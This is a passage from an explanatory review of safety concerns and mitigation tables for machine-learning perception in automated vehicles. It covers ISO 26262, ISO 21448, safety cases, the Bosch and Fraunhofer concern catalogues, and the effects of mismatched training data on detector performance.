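# Mapping safety concerns to mitigations for machine learning in automated vehicles, and its use in certification

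## Why do learned driving components need their own safety argument?

An automated vehicle does some or all of the driving itself. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into a description of lanes, signs and other road users, and planning software uses that description to decide when to steer and brake. Engineers build much of the perception software with machine learning, so its behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Such a component can be right nearly all the time and still fail on a scene that a human driver would handle easily. Its makers therefore need an argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

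The safety argument for a learned component often starts from a concern-to-mitigation table. Safety concerns are underlying issues with the component that can cause unsafe errors or make its safety hard to judge. The table pairs each concern with one or more mitigations, which are measures in design, data, testing or operation that reduce the concern or its consequences. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), an early example from engineers at the German car-parts supplier Bosch, paired nine concerns with ten mitigations. The reasons for working this way are easiest to see in a single component, a neural network that must detect stop signs in camera images.

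### Training on labelled images

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. A network that detects stop signs takes the pixel values of an image, and each layer combines and transforms the numbers it receives. The network then outputs boxes around possible stop signs, each with a probability. The result depends on the network's parameters, which are numbers inside the layers that are adjusted during training.

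In supervised training, people first collect images and label them, here by drawing a box around every stop sign. A loss function then measures how badly the network's output fits the labels. The usual choice, as Willers and colleagues describe it, is the negative log-likelihood:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $\theta$ the parameters, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. An image of a stop sign adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network assigns 90% probability to the correct label, and about 2.3 if it assigns 10%. An algorithm called gradient descent calculates and makes a small change to each parameter to lower the total loss, and repeats this many times.

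The engineers in this procedure choose the images, the labels, the loss and the layout of the layers, but they don't specify what a stop sign looks like. The network learns whatever correlations between pixels and labels reduce the loss. These may involve the sign's octagonal shape and red paint, but they may also involve background hedges if most of the signs in the training images happened to stand in front of them.

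The missing specification is why developers use machine learning. Willers and colleagues observe that no one can describe pedestrians in enough variety for a rule-based program to recognise every one. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the same reason for using learning in perception generally. Even a stop sign is hard to specify, because traffic law fixes its shape and colour but not how it appears on camera, where it may be tilted, dirty, backlit or half behind a branch.

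In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. Willers and colleagues note that the causal relation between a neural network's input and its prediction is hard to derive. This hampers standard methods such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers reason backwards from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) add in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a later paper from Bosch, that two networks can perform equally well but have entirely different weaknesses. Engineers therefore cannot identify a network's weaknesses from its performance score alone.

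### What a test score depends on

Engineers test a trained network on images they kept out of training. Suppose it misses 10 of 1,000 stop signs. We can expect it to miss about 1% of the signs on the road if we accept an assumption from statistical learning theory, that the training images, the test images and the images met in operation are independent samples from the same probability distribution. "Independent" means that one image carries no information about which image comes next, and "the same distribution" means that every kind of scene turns up as often in the data as it does on the road. If both conditions hold, ordinary statistics gives an estimated range of roughly 0.4% to 1.6% for the true miss rate.

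Independent test images are hard to get because vehicles record video. If the 1,000 images show 20 signs filmed for 50 frames each, a network that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next, and the test provides closer to 20 independent observations than 1,000.

The same-distribution condition is even harder to meet on an open road, because the world changes after engineers have collected their data. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets, so a network would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. Cameras also age, and a new camera model produces different pixel values for the same street. Even if nothing changed, the world would be too varied to sample. According to Willers and colleagues, some dangerous scenes are so rare that capturing them by chance would take a practically impossible amount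 of driving.

Rare scenes can be staged and added to the test set, but the set is then no longer a random sample of the road, and its score no longer estimates the failure rate there. Willers and colleagues consider a separate test set for such scenes, but note that engineers can hardly know in advance which situations are rare for a network, because it receives pixel values and has no concept of a scene. Abrecht and colleagues are more willing to give up random sampling when the aim is to measure the influence of one factor, such as fog. That influence and the failure rate on the road are different quantities, so a single percentage cannot report both.

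Standard training also weights errors differently from safety engineering. Safety engineers commonly define risk as how often a situation arises (exposure) multiplied by how bad the outcome would be (severity). A standard loss function gives every image the same weight, so training accounts for how often situations appear in the data. Engineers have to add severity themselves, for instance by giving more weight to signs at busy junctions.

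Developers can reduce the problem by restricting where and when the system drives. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, times of day and traffic, in which they intend the system to work. For the stop-sign camera, it might be the town streets of one country, by day or under street lighting, without snow, at up to 50 km/h. The system then doesn't need to handle snow-covered signs, provided the vehicle can tell that it is snowing. But an ODD describes conditions in words, which don't determine what the images will look like. "Rain" covers both a drizzle at noon and a cloudburst at dusk with headlights shining into the lens. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that an ODD can only be a coarse description, useful for planning what data to collect.

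### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers had a safety standard for electronics before learned perception became common. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), addresses hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. It covers random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that dies, and systematic failures, such as a programming mistake present in every copy of the software. It has four integrity levels, from A to D, with D the strictest, and the level determines which of the standard's requirements apply. ISO 26262 covers both a loose connector that freezes the camera image and a coding error that swaps the red and blue channels.

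A network can fail to detect a stop sign half hidden by a branch even when the camera works perfectly and the code has no bugs. Nothing has malfunctioned in this case, because the system works as it was built to, but it does not perform well enough. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is itself safe, and its requirements concern departures from that function.

ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), addresses the remaining hazards (ISO, 2022). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in specification or performance that can cause a hazard even when nothing is broken. The causes ISO lists include an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to varying sensor input, and the introduction identifies machine learning as an area where they matter. The guidance covers design, testing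 and the period after sale.

The line between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could count as a systematic fault, but keeps the two apart because the countermeasures differ. In the stop sign example, no code review would reveal that the training images lacked a certain kind of sign. Both standards are under revision. Work on a new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, and the comment period on a draft of the vocabulary part of ISO 26262 closed in March 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*.

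### From missing data to a car that does not stop

ISO 21448 contains a model of how a weakness turns into danger. The Bosch engineers put one link in front of it, the safety concern. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the whole chain with a stop sign of a kind that the network has never met:

1. The safety concern is that the training images include no signs of this kind.
2. The functional insufficiency is that the trained network cannot recognise them. It does no harm on streets where only familiar signs stand.
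3. The triggering condition, a circumstance on the road that activates the insufficiency, is the vehicle's arrival at a junction with the unfamiliar sign.
4. The output insufficiency, the wrong or missing output that results, is that the network reports no stop sign.
5. The hazardous behaviour is that the vehicle drives into the junction without stopping.

Harm follows only if someone is also in the way and nobody regains control in time. No hazard arises if the network mistakes the new sign for a different one that also requires stopping, because the vehicle still stops. If the vehicle also has a map of stop junctions, the network's miss becomes dangerous only when the map is wrong too. ISO calls this combination of failures a multiple-point functional insufficiency.

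The second link can take two forms. If the developers never listed the new sign among those the system must handle, ISO calls the problem an insufficiency of specification, and the requirements need to change. If they listed it and the network still fails, ISO calls it a performance insufficiency, and the system needs a better network or sensor. The triggering condition can come from the driver too. In one of ISO's examples, a driver switches on a motorway function in a town, and the vehicle does not detect a stop sign. The system can also detect a hazard that isn't there. In another of ISO's examples, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes unnecessarily.

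Abrecht and colleagues argue that engineers should not skip the early links and address the missed sign directly, because the same failure can have different causes. In their variant of the example, somebody has placed an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead a network, in the scene. The network again misses the stop sign, but the underlying concern is now brittleness, meaning large changes in output from input changes that should not matter. Thousands of extra images of the new sign would not reduce it. The argument is sound, although the patch fits ISO 21448 less neatly than the unfamiliar sign does, because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and a deliberate attack may well count as one.

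### Claims, sub-claims and evidence

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Industries that use safety cases include nuclear, defence and railways. According to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, safety cases were almost entirely prose before researchers at York developed a diagram notation for them. Long prose makes it hard to see which evidence supports which claim. In Goal Structuring Notation, each claim is a node called a goal, linked to the sub-claims and evidence beneath it. A strategy node explains how a goal breaks down, and a solution node points to evidence. Context and assumption nodes record what the argument takes for granted.

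A small argument for the camera network could read:

- Goal: within the ODD, the network detects stop signs early enough for the vehicle to stop.
- Strategy: argue separately over each condition that can hide or alter a sign, such as glare, rain, dirt, foliage and unfamiliar design.
- Solution: a report of tests under each condition, on signs from towns that do not appear in the training data.

The ODD would be attached to the goal as context, and "the camera and brakes work as designed" would be an assumption, which the team can support with its ISO 26262 work. This layout also lets a critic see which steps to challenge. The strategy holds only if the list of conditions is complete, and the solution supports the goal only if the tested signs resemble those the vehicle will meet, neither of which is certain on an open road.

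There is also a gap between what component tests measure, such as missed signs, and the crashes the public cares about. Salay and colleagues found that existing safety cases tended to leave out the steps linking the two. In one template they examined, a sample vehicle-level claim allowed at most 89 crashes per million miles, and a sample component-level claim had a detector identify traffic lights in 87% of images, but no argument showed how the detection rate affected the crash rate. They propose to fill the gap by working out which sequences of perception errors cause a crash in a given driving situation. For the stop sign, the duration of a miss would matter a great deal. At 50 km/h and 30 images a second, the vehicle travels less than half a metre during a one-frame miss but about 28 metres during a two-second miss, which may be all the distance it had for braking.

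Engineers put a table between the list of problems and the safety case because the two do not match one to one. In the table by Willers and colleagues, testing appears against four of the nine concerns, while poor labelling has a single entry, labelling guidelines. Abrecht and colleagues note that sensor fusion, the combining of several sensors, can help against both adversarial patches and detections that flicker from frame to frame. The table shows such overlaps, which a diagram of claims hides, along with possible mitigations, which a bare list of concerns omits. It also lets a team see which concerns have no measure against them before anyone starts to write the argument. Abrecht and colleagues expect a list of concerns to carry over from one driving project to the next, whereas a mitigation usually needs adapting to the system and task. They also report that the idea of safety concerns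 influenced ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. For the safety case, each row supplies a candidate sub-claim (that the team has dealt with this concern) and a first idea of the evidence. The table does not specify how much evidence is enough, as Willers and colleagues acknowledged when they published theirs.

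## Which safety concerns do the tables list, and which mitigations do they assign?

Several groups have published lists of safety concerns for learned perception, each with five to fourteen entries. The table by Willers and colleagues is the best starting point because later authors revised, built on or criticized it. It covers deep neural networks that interpret sensor data for driver assistance or automated driving, for example by detecting objects or assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road or pedestrian.

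### Nine concerns and ten mitigations

The table below puts the nine concerns into plain words and gives every mitigation that Willers and colleagues assign to each.

| Safety concern | What it means | Mitigations assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution mismatch | The development data do not represent the conditions on the road well enough. | Data acquisition strategy; reliable confidence output; testing; analysis of test results; labelling guidelines |
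| Distributional shift over time | The world changes after release, for instance when new vehicle models appear. | Reliable confidence output; continuous updating |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Engineers cannot trace how the network gets from an input to a prediction. | Gray-box methods |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Nobody knows what the network will do in dangerous scenes that hardly ever occur. | Data acquisition strategy; reliable confidence output; testing; analysis of test results; continuous updating |
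| Unreliable confidence | The network's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. | Reliable confidence output; gray-box methods; testing |
| Brittleness | Noise, weather, a rotated object or a deliberate attack changes the output far more than it should. | Reliable confidence output; threat models and adversarial defences; testing; analysis of test results; continuous updating |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data | Test images resemble training images, or developers tune the network to the test set, so the score comes out too high. | Data partitioning guidelines |
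| Dependence on labelling quality | Wrong labels distort both the training and the test result. | Labelling guidelines |
| Metrics that ignore safety | Average scores count harmless and dangerous errors alike. | Safety-based evaluation |

The mitigations range from written rules to methods that were still open research in 2020. The last column below gives the number of concerns each mitigation is listed for.

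| Mitigation | What engineers do | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition strategy | Work out which weather, roads, objects and sensor positions the data must cover, collect them, and search the raw data for gaps. | 2 |
| Reliable confidence output | Correct the network's probabilities, or add a method that estimates uncertainty, so that a low value flags a doubtful prediction. | 5 |
| Gray-box methods | Show which parts of an image drove a prediction, or have the network output attributes that people can interpret. | 2 |
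| Threat models and adversarial defences | State what an attacker could plausibly do, and prepare the network to withstand it. | 1 |
| Testing | Test known difficult cases on purpose, and collect random field data to find unknown ones. | 4 |
| Analysis of test results | Look for patterns in the errors and doubtful predictions after each round of development, then change the network or the data. | 3 |
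| Data partitioning guidelines | Set rules that keep related images, such as the frames of one video, in the same dataset. | 1 |
| Labelling guidelines | Set rules for labelling, check that people follow them, and record extra facts such as the weather. | 2 |
| Safety-based evaluation | Judge errors by what they mean for the vehicle, including how long they last. | 1 |
| Continuous updating | Collect novel data from vehicles in use, retrain the network and install the new version. | 3 |

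The entry "testing" covers two activities that Willers and colleagues separate in their text. In the first, engineers stage cases they already expect to be difficult, such as a smudged windscreen. They can find such cases with HAZOP, an established procedure for working through the ways a system might malfunction. The second uses random field data, because cases that nobody expected turn up only by chance. "Continuous updating" means that vehicles send new data to a data centre, where engineers train and validate the next version of the network. The network does not learn while the car is driving, because a car has too little computing power and too little supervision to validate a network that keeps changing.

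The same paper illustrates the concern about metrics with a car driving at 30 km/h whose network misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss almost certainly makes no difference to safety, but common metrics count it the same as a miss directly in front of the car, so the network looks less safe than it is. Abrecht and colleagues also describe the more worrying opposite case, in which the network looks safer than it is because results on many easy images hide its failures on difficult ones.

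### Reading the table as a matrix

The table lists nine concerns and ten mitigations, and it contains 24 of the 90 possible pairs. Distribution mismatch, rare critical situations and brittleness account for 15 of the 24. Each of these concerns has five mitigations, but three of the five are the same for all of them: confidence output, testing and analysis of test results.

The table assigns reliable confidence output to five of the nine concerns, more than any other mitigation. Unlike most of the others, it limits the consequences of an error instead of making the error less likely. Better training data make a network less likely to miss an unfamiliar stop sign. If the network still misses the sign, a low confidence value gives the rest of the vehicle a chance to react, for instance by relying more on another sensor, starting an emergency manoeuvre or handing control to the driver. The table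 does not distinguish between these two kinds of mitigation, although a safety case would have to argue for them in different ways.

The five rows that use confidence output depend on that confidence being reliable, and unreliable confidence is itself one of the nine concerns. A network that is confidently wrong about unfamiliar scenes therefore weakens the argument in all five rows. The evidence on how often networks do this appears later, with the measures themselves.

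The tables assign one mitigation each to four concerns: incomprehensible behaviour, separation of test data, labelling quality and metrics. One may be enough for separation and labelling. For separation, a team can require that all frames of one video go into the same dataset, and a reviewer can check that they do. Metrics are harder to devise because somebody has to decide which missed objects matter to safety.

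Incomprehensible behaviour is much harder to mitigate. Willers and colleagues concede that the black box is unlikely to become a white box in the foreseeable future. They add that gray-box methods do not permit an analytical safety evaluation, and that engineers would still have to show that these methods are trustworthy. Labelling and incomprehensible behaviour have one entry each in the table, but the mitigation for labelling comes much closer to solving the problem. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how well a team has dealt with a concern.

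Some of the links also have little explanation. At least three appear in the table but not in the descriptions of the mitigations: testing against unreliable confidence, analysis of test results against distribution mismatch, and updating against brittleness. The first two make sense, because engineers measure calibration on a test set, and a careful look at the errors can reveal which kinds of image are missing from the data. The third is less obvious, because a retrained network isn't guaranteed to be less brittle than the old one. The description of confidence output also doesn't discuss four of the five concerns that the table links it to, so the reader has to infer the reasoning from the definition of unreliable confidence.

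The table also has no entry pairing the data acquisition strategy with distributional shift over time. Yet in describing that strategy, Willers and colleagues advise engineers to allow for predictable changes during the product's life, such as ageing sensors. This is a measure against such shift. An empty cell therefore does not prove that a measure doesn't help, since Willers and colleagues may not have thought of the pair or may not have considered it worth an entry.

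### From nine concerns to fourteen

Two of the four original authors, Stephanie Abrecht and Shervin Raafatnia, later revised the list with two new colleagues from Bosch, after discussing it with safety experts and collecting feedback from engineers who were using it. The revised list has fourteen concerns in four categories. Six concerns stayed the same apart from some new names, three were expanded, and two are new.

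| Category | Safety concern | Change from the list of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Limited specifiability: nobody can describe the ODD in full detail. | Split from distribution mismatch |
| Open-world context | Insufficient coverage: a finite dataset misses parts of the ODD. | Split from distribution mismatch |
| Open-world context | Distributional shift over time | Same |
| Data preparation | Leakage: information about the test data reaches the developers or the training data. | Same (was inadequate separation) |
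| Data preparation | Insufficient labelling quality | Same |
| Data preparation | Data biases: imbalances in the data shape the network in unintended ways. | Split from distribution mismatch |
| Data preparation | Domain mismatch: development data come from other cameras, regions or simulations than the data in operation. | Split from distribution mismatch |
| Network characteristics | Side effects of model building: choices of data, loss function or layout do unnoticed harm. | New |
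| Network characteristics | Difficulty of quantifying uncertainty | Extended from unreliable confidence |
| Network characteristics | Brittleness | Same |
| Network characteristics | Incomprehensibility | Same |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment: what developers intend, what they specify and what the network does differ. | New |
| Analysis and evaluation | Evaluation that ignores safety | Extended from metrics |
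| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases | Same |

Most of the growth comes from splitting distribution mismatch into four concerns. For example, wheelchair users are rarer in traffic than people on foot, so a dataset may contain too few of them for the network to learn from, which is a coverage problem. Adding more pictures of wheelchair users may change how well the network detects everyone else, which is a bias the developers introduced. If the added pictures come from a simulator, there may also be a domain mismatch. The split is useful because the original table had one row for all of these problems, and a team could have ticked it off after dealing with only one.

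The concern about model building exists because the 2020 paper treated training as a black box. Choices developers make during training can have harmful side effects. For example, training a network to resist adversarial attacks may lower its performance on ordinary images, and a standard loss function penalizes mistaking a person for road no more than mistaking a bus for a truck. Abrecht and colleagues want developers to justify such choices with evidence about their possible side effects.

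Misalignment is a more debatable addition. The paper acknowledges that one could leave intentions and specifications to systems engineering, but includes the concern because training creates the network's behaviour indirectly, so systems, safety and machine learning engineers have to work it out together.

An organisation can also use the categories to decide whether data engineers, machine learning engineers or testers should take up a concern. Two of the four categories, open-world context and evaluation, apply to any component of an automated vehicle, whether or not it uses machine learning. They contain six of the fourteen concerns, so replacing the neural network with hand-written rules would not remove every concern.

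Some concerns in the tables overlap intentionally. For example, a tool that detects drifting data can help with both distributional shift over time and domain mismatch. The two concerns remain separate because a manufacturer chooses its own cameras but cannot choose what other people will be driving in five years.

The definition of a safety concern also changed, and the 2020 version was better because it included issues that only make a network hard to assess. Abrecht and colleagues count only sources of a functional insufficiency, which fits some of their own entries badly. Leakage, for example, inflates a network's score but does not by itself make the network worse at detecting stop signs.

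Most visibly, the revision drops the mitigation column. It describes the concerns first and leaves mitigations to later work, because mitigations transfer less well between projects than concerns do. Some mitigations still appear in the text as examples, such as a test set that developers never see, or separate scores for groups of people who are rare in the data. Dropping the column is defensible, since whether sensor fusion helps against brittleness, for example, depends on which sensors the vehicle has. But the revision no longer works as a checklist, and each team has to identify mitigations for its own vehicle.

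The list of concerns is meant only for perception networks that learn from labelled data or automatically derived labels, in a system whose design and intended use stay fixed. Abrecht and colleagues note that end-to-end driving, where every step from sensor data to driving decisions is learned, brings further challenges.

### Other ways to divide the problem

A few months before Bosch's engineers drew up their table, Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019) published one with the axes swapped, in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*. The team, mostly from the Fraunhofer research institute IESE in Germany, listed 54 engineering methods and noted which of ten challenges each method addresses. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), from Volkswagen and the supplier Valeo, instead names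 five weaknesses of neural networks: lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency.

*A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods* (Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu, 2022), from Tampere University in Finland, sorts concerns by whether faults arise in training, evaluation or use. Its list is for image-based systems in general. Bakhshi Germi's dissertation, *Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024), reprints the paper, revises its list, and takes examples from forestry machines and port cranes as well as cars. The most recent table, in Pavlitska's *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), marks which standards and laws cover which of the five weaknesses from the Valeo and Volkswagen paper. It marks no weakness as covered by ISO 26262, and it lists no mitigations.

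| Catalogue | Rows | Set against the rows | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler and colleagues | 54 methods | 10 challenges | 79 |
| Willers and colleagues | 9 concerns | 10 mitigations | 24 |
| Sämann and colleagues | 5 weaknesses | Safety mechanisms from 7 development stages | None yet |
| Bakhshi Germi | 8 concerns in 3 stages | 8 mitigations | 1 for each concern |
| Abrecht and colleagues | 14 concerns in 4 categories | Nothing | None |
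| Pavlitska | Standards and laws | 5 weaknesses | Marks for coverage |

All the lists of problems include, in some form, poor performance on data unlike the training data, sensitivity to disturbed inputs, and opacity. They otherwise differ, partly because a problem that one list names as a concern may appear in another only through a method that addresses it. The Bosch table lists inadequate separation of training and test data as a concern, while Adler and colleagues list separating the data as one of many methods that help with verification. They also don't include unreliable confidence among their ten challenges, but they link uncertainty estimation, as a method, to four of them, and no other method has more links.

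Sämann and colleagues treat slow computation as a separate weakness, because a late detection can be as bad as a missed one and cars have little spare hardware for backup networks. The original Bosch table leaves it out, and the revision puts it under evaluation. The Tampere list has rows for defective hardware and for a badly chosen network design. Carmakers would normally handle defective hardware under ISO 26262, but network design was a real gap in the Bosch table, which the concern about model building later filled.

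The lists also differ in how directly they identify causes. "Lack of generalisation" is a symptom. A network may perform badly because it was trained on European streets and now drives in Asia, or because carmakers have released new models since its training. The revised Bosch list would call the first a domain mismatch and the second a distributional shift over time, and the measures against them differ. Abrecht and colleagues themselves object that the five weaknesses are properties that networks lack, and that an engineer needs to know why they lack them. A short list of symptoms is still useful, for example for comparing standards at a glance.

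Sämann and colleagues arrange their mitigation mechanisms by development stage, from the choice of network design to maintenance after sale. They left connecting these mechanisms to the five weaknesses for future work, so their paper offers two lists rather than a table. They say they cannot recommend any mechanism for objects that newly appear on the road. Other tables follow the safety life cycle more closely. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) describes one by Schwalbe and Schels (2020) that sets out promising approaches and open challenges along that cycle.

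Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu, from Tampere, found the earlier lists vague and objected that they didn't tell engineers what to do if a mitigation fails. They therefore discuss the limits of each mitigation and add a backup plan. For example, one concern is unsuitable metrics and benchmarks, for which they propose new metrics that give dangerous errors more weight. They note that competing companies rarely share metrics and benchmarks, so they suggest as a backup that the companies pay an outside association to develop them for everyone.

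This is more useful than a list of names, but the backups soon became the main mitigations. In 2022, the listed mitigation for opacity was to visualise what the network responds to. According to the 2022 paper, engineers could not use the results to verify a network under traditional standards, and the suggested backup was safety-case arguments. By 2024, these arguments had become the listed mitigation. That is close to circular, because a safety case needs evidence about the network, and opacity makes that evidence hard to get.

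### How the authors made their lists

Adler and colleagues documented their procedure most fully. They refined a search query thirteen times and ran it on the literature database Scopus in September 2018, which returned 885 documents. Pairs of researchers screened the titles and abstracts for neural networks in a safety-critical role and kept 185. They dropped 28 of these, about 15%, only because they could not obtain the full text, and reading the rest reduced the set to 43. Four researchers then divided the remaining papers among themselves and marked every passage that mentioned a challenge or a method. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked the markings a second time.

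In total, there are 79 links between methods and challenges. The team took 65 from the literature and added 14 from its own judgement so that every method would address at least one challenge. Verification and validation has 23 methods, while robustness against adversarial attacks has only two. These numbers measure how much researchers had written by 2018 about networks in safety-critical roles, not how well anyone had solved the problem, which the team left out of scope.

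Adler and colleagues are confident that their list covers all the challenges researchers were working on at the time, which is a narrower claim than covering every challenge that exists. For instance, their ten challenges do not include changes in the world after training, which matter a great deal for a car that stays on the road for years.

Willers and colleagues objected that no one had yet shown the Fraunhofer list to be valid or its methods to be effective. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own table. They don't describe how they arrived at its nine concerns.

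Sämann and colleagues say that their five weaknesses give comprehensive coverage because they cover a network's input, inner workings, output and hardware needs. They could still have missed weaknesses within each of these areas, and they warn that industry should not take their strategy as comprehensive and valid. Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu call the Bosch list incomplete and their own "practical, complete", yet theirs has no row for test data that leak into training. The number of entries also depends partly on how concerns are grouped. Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu presented nine concerns at a workshop in 2022, but the dissertation has eight because it merges metrics with benchmarks.

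None of these works reports checking its list against independent evidence, such as a record of perception failures on the road. The closest thing to a test is the revision of the Bosch list. After engineers had used the original nine concerns for a few years, their feedback led to two additions and the splitting of one concern into four, which brought the total to fourteen. This suggests that the original list was incomplete, and it gives no particular reason to think that the revised list is complete.

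### The project behind the early lists

Much of this work comes from KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI"), a project on perception for automated driving that the German economics ministry funded and that English texts usually call "Safe AI". It paid for part of the research behind the Bosch table and for the work of Sämann and colleagues at Valeo and Volkswagen. The two groups also knew each other's work. Willers and colleagues thank Peter Schlicht of Volkswagen, who co-wrote the list of five weaknesses, for reviewing their paper. Sämann and colleagues thank two of the Bosch authors for discussions.

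According to Abrecht and colleagues, the project used safety concerns to organise its safety argument and to decide which mitigations to develop. Mock and colleagues described a safety argument that systematically covers the concerns and their mitigations. Houben and colleagues surveyed practical methods for each area, so the project catalogued solutions as well as problems.

Because the Bosch paper and the Valeo and Volkswagen paper share an origin, their agreement on brittleness and opacity is hardly independent confirmation. The overlap with the Fraunhofer list is somewhat better evidence, because that list came from a separately funded literature search, although the Bosch authors had read it. The disagreements are more informative. Two groups in the same project, in contact with each other and writing at about the same time, divided the same problem differently, one into nine concerns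 and the other into five weaknesses. The number of rows in such a table evidently depends a good deal on who draws it up.

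## How well can mismatched training data and a changing road environment be mitigated?

A stop-sign network can receive images that are poorly represented in its training data for four reasons. Its developers may never have thought of a condition, such as low sun reflecting off a wet road, since no description of an ODD is complete. They may have too few examples of a known condition because it is rare, even though it could be severe. Their examples may come from the wrong domain, such as another camera, another country or a simulator. Finally, conditions may have changed since they recorded the data, for example because new vehicle types have appeared or the camera has aged.

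Willers and colleagues group the first and third problems in one row, but keeping all four separate makes it easier to choose a mitigation. For example, recording another thousand hours of driving in Germany will capture more rare situations, but it won't capture Japanese stop signs or vehicles that go on sale next year.

### Why a mismatch misleads

Suppose the network misses 1% of stop signs in clear weather and 10% in heavy rain. Its overall miss rate is a weighted average:

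$$E = \sum_k w_k e_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of signs that appear under condition $k$, and $e_k$ is the miss rate under that condition. If 2% of the test images show heavy rain, the measured miss rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%. On roads where 15% of signs appear in heavy rain, the same network misses 2.35%, about twice the measured rate.

A team that knows the share of rain on the road can correct for this by reweighting the two miss rates. But the correction needs a good estimate of the miss rate in rain, and if 2% of a 1,000-sign test set was recorded in rain, that is only 20 signs. A 10% miss rate on those signs is two misses. One miss fewer or more would change the corrected estimate to 1.6% or 3.1%.

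The four problems affect different parts of the formula. An unlisted condition has no term in the sum, so nobody can correct for it. A rare situation has such a small $w_k$ that it barely changes $E$, however bad the outcome. Data from the wrong domain give a wrong value for $e_k$. Over time, both the shares $w_k$ and the miss rates $e_k$ change.

### How much weather and geography matter

Most detection studies report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night. YOLO11m, which scored best in clear weather, lost none of its score in fog, 24% in both rain and snow, and 54% at night. The night-time loss was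 22% for cars, 35% for people and 91% for trucks, although the night images contained only 22 trucks.

These numbers probably reflect more than the weather. The clear images came from one dataset and the bad-weather images from another, so other things changed along with the weather. Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the environment, but their design cannot establish that. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather. Fog is unlikely to help a camera, so the foggy scenes were probably easier in some other way.

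A change of location can degrade planning as well as detection. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a planner only on data from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. The average distance between its planned path and the human driver's path was 0.61 m in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 m in Singapore. The collision rate of the planned paths rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. This is a hard test because traffic in Singapore keeps to the left, and a sensible ODD for a system developed in Boston would exclude Singapore.

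Detectors can also perform worse when their training data come from other parts of the same country. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, tested detectors in two urban districts of South Korea. One detector, DETR3D, scored 48.8 mAP after training on 24,000 frames from those districts, but only 40.0 after training on almost twice as many frames (47,000) from elsewhere in the country.

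### Listing the conditions and counting them

Once a team has listed the ODD factors and collected matching data, Willers and colleagues want it to check that each variation occurs in the data and to measure how often.

For example, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses training, validation and test data from separate places, but with approximately the same mix of conditions, which the researchers derived from real-world driving. About 52% of the data are urban and 4% rural; 84% come from daytime and 9% from night; and 70% show dry roads, 25% wet roads and 5% snow or ice.

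A dataset can pass such a check and still lack some combinations of conditions. If the three factors were independent, rural roads at night with snow or ice would make up 0.04 × 0.09 × 0.05 = 0.018% of the data, or 18 frames in 100,000. Even if the dataset contained no such frames, each individual share would be almost exactly on target. Ten factors with five values each have nearly ten million combinations. A team could instead check every pair of values, of which there are only 1,125, but it could then miss a hazard that needs three conditions at once.

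*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every driving situation. It argues that a complex ODD needs a more general description than a tree of categories, one that also captures how things in a scene relate to each other.

Counting conditions also requires labels for them, which older recordings may lack. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes how to plan new recordings around the gaps in existing datasets, and notes that some ODD elements are harder to extract than others. Outside services can supply some of the missing information, though perhaps less accurately. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) instead uses vision-language models, which relate images to text, to describe driving scenes with the taxonomy of ODD terms in the ISO 34503 standard. This could save a lot of labelling, but any mistakes the models make will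 carry over into the counts.

### Searching a learned representation for gaps

A description in words doesn't determine an image's pixels, so engineers also have to search the raw data for gaps. Willers and colleagues suggest using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. Similar images tend to get similar numbers, so engineers can look for combinations of numbers that few or no images have.

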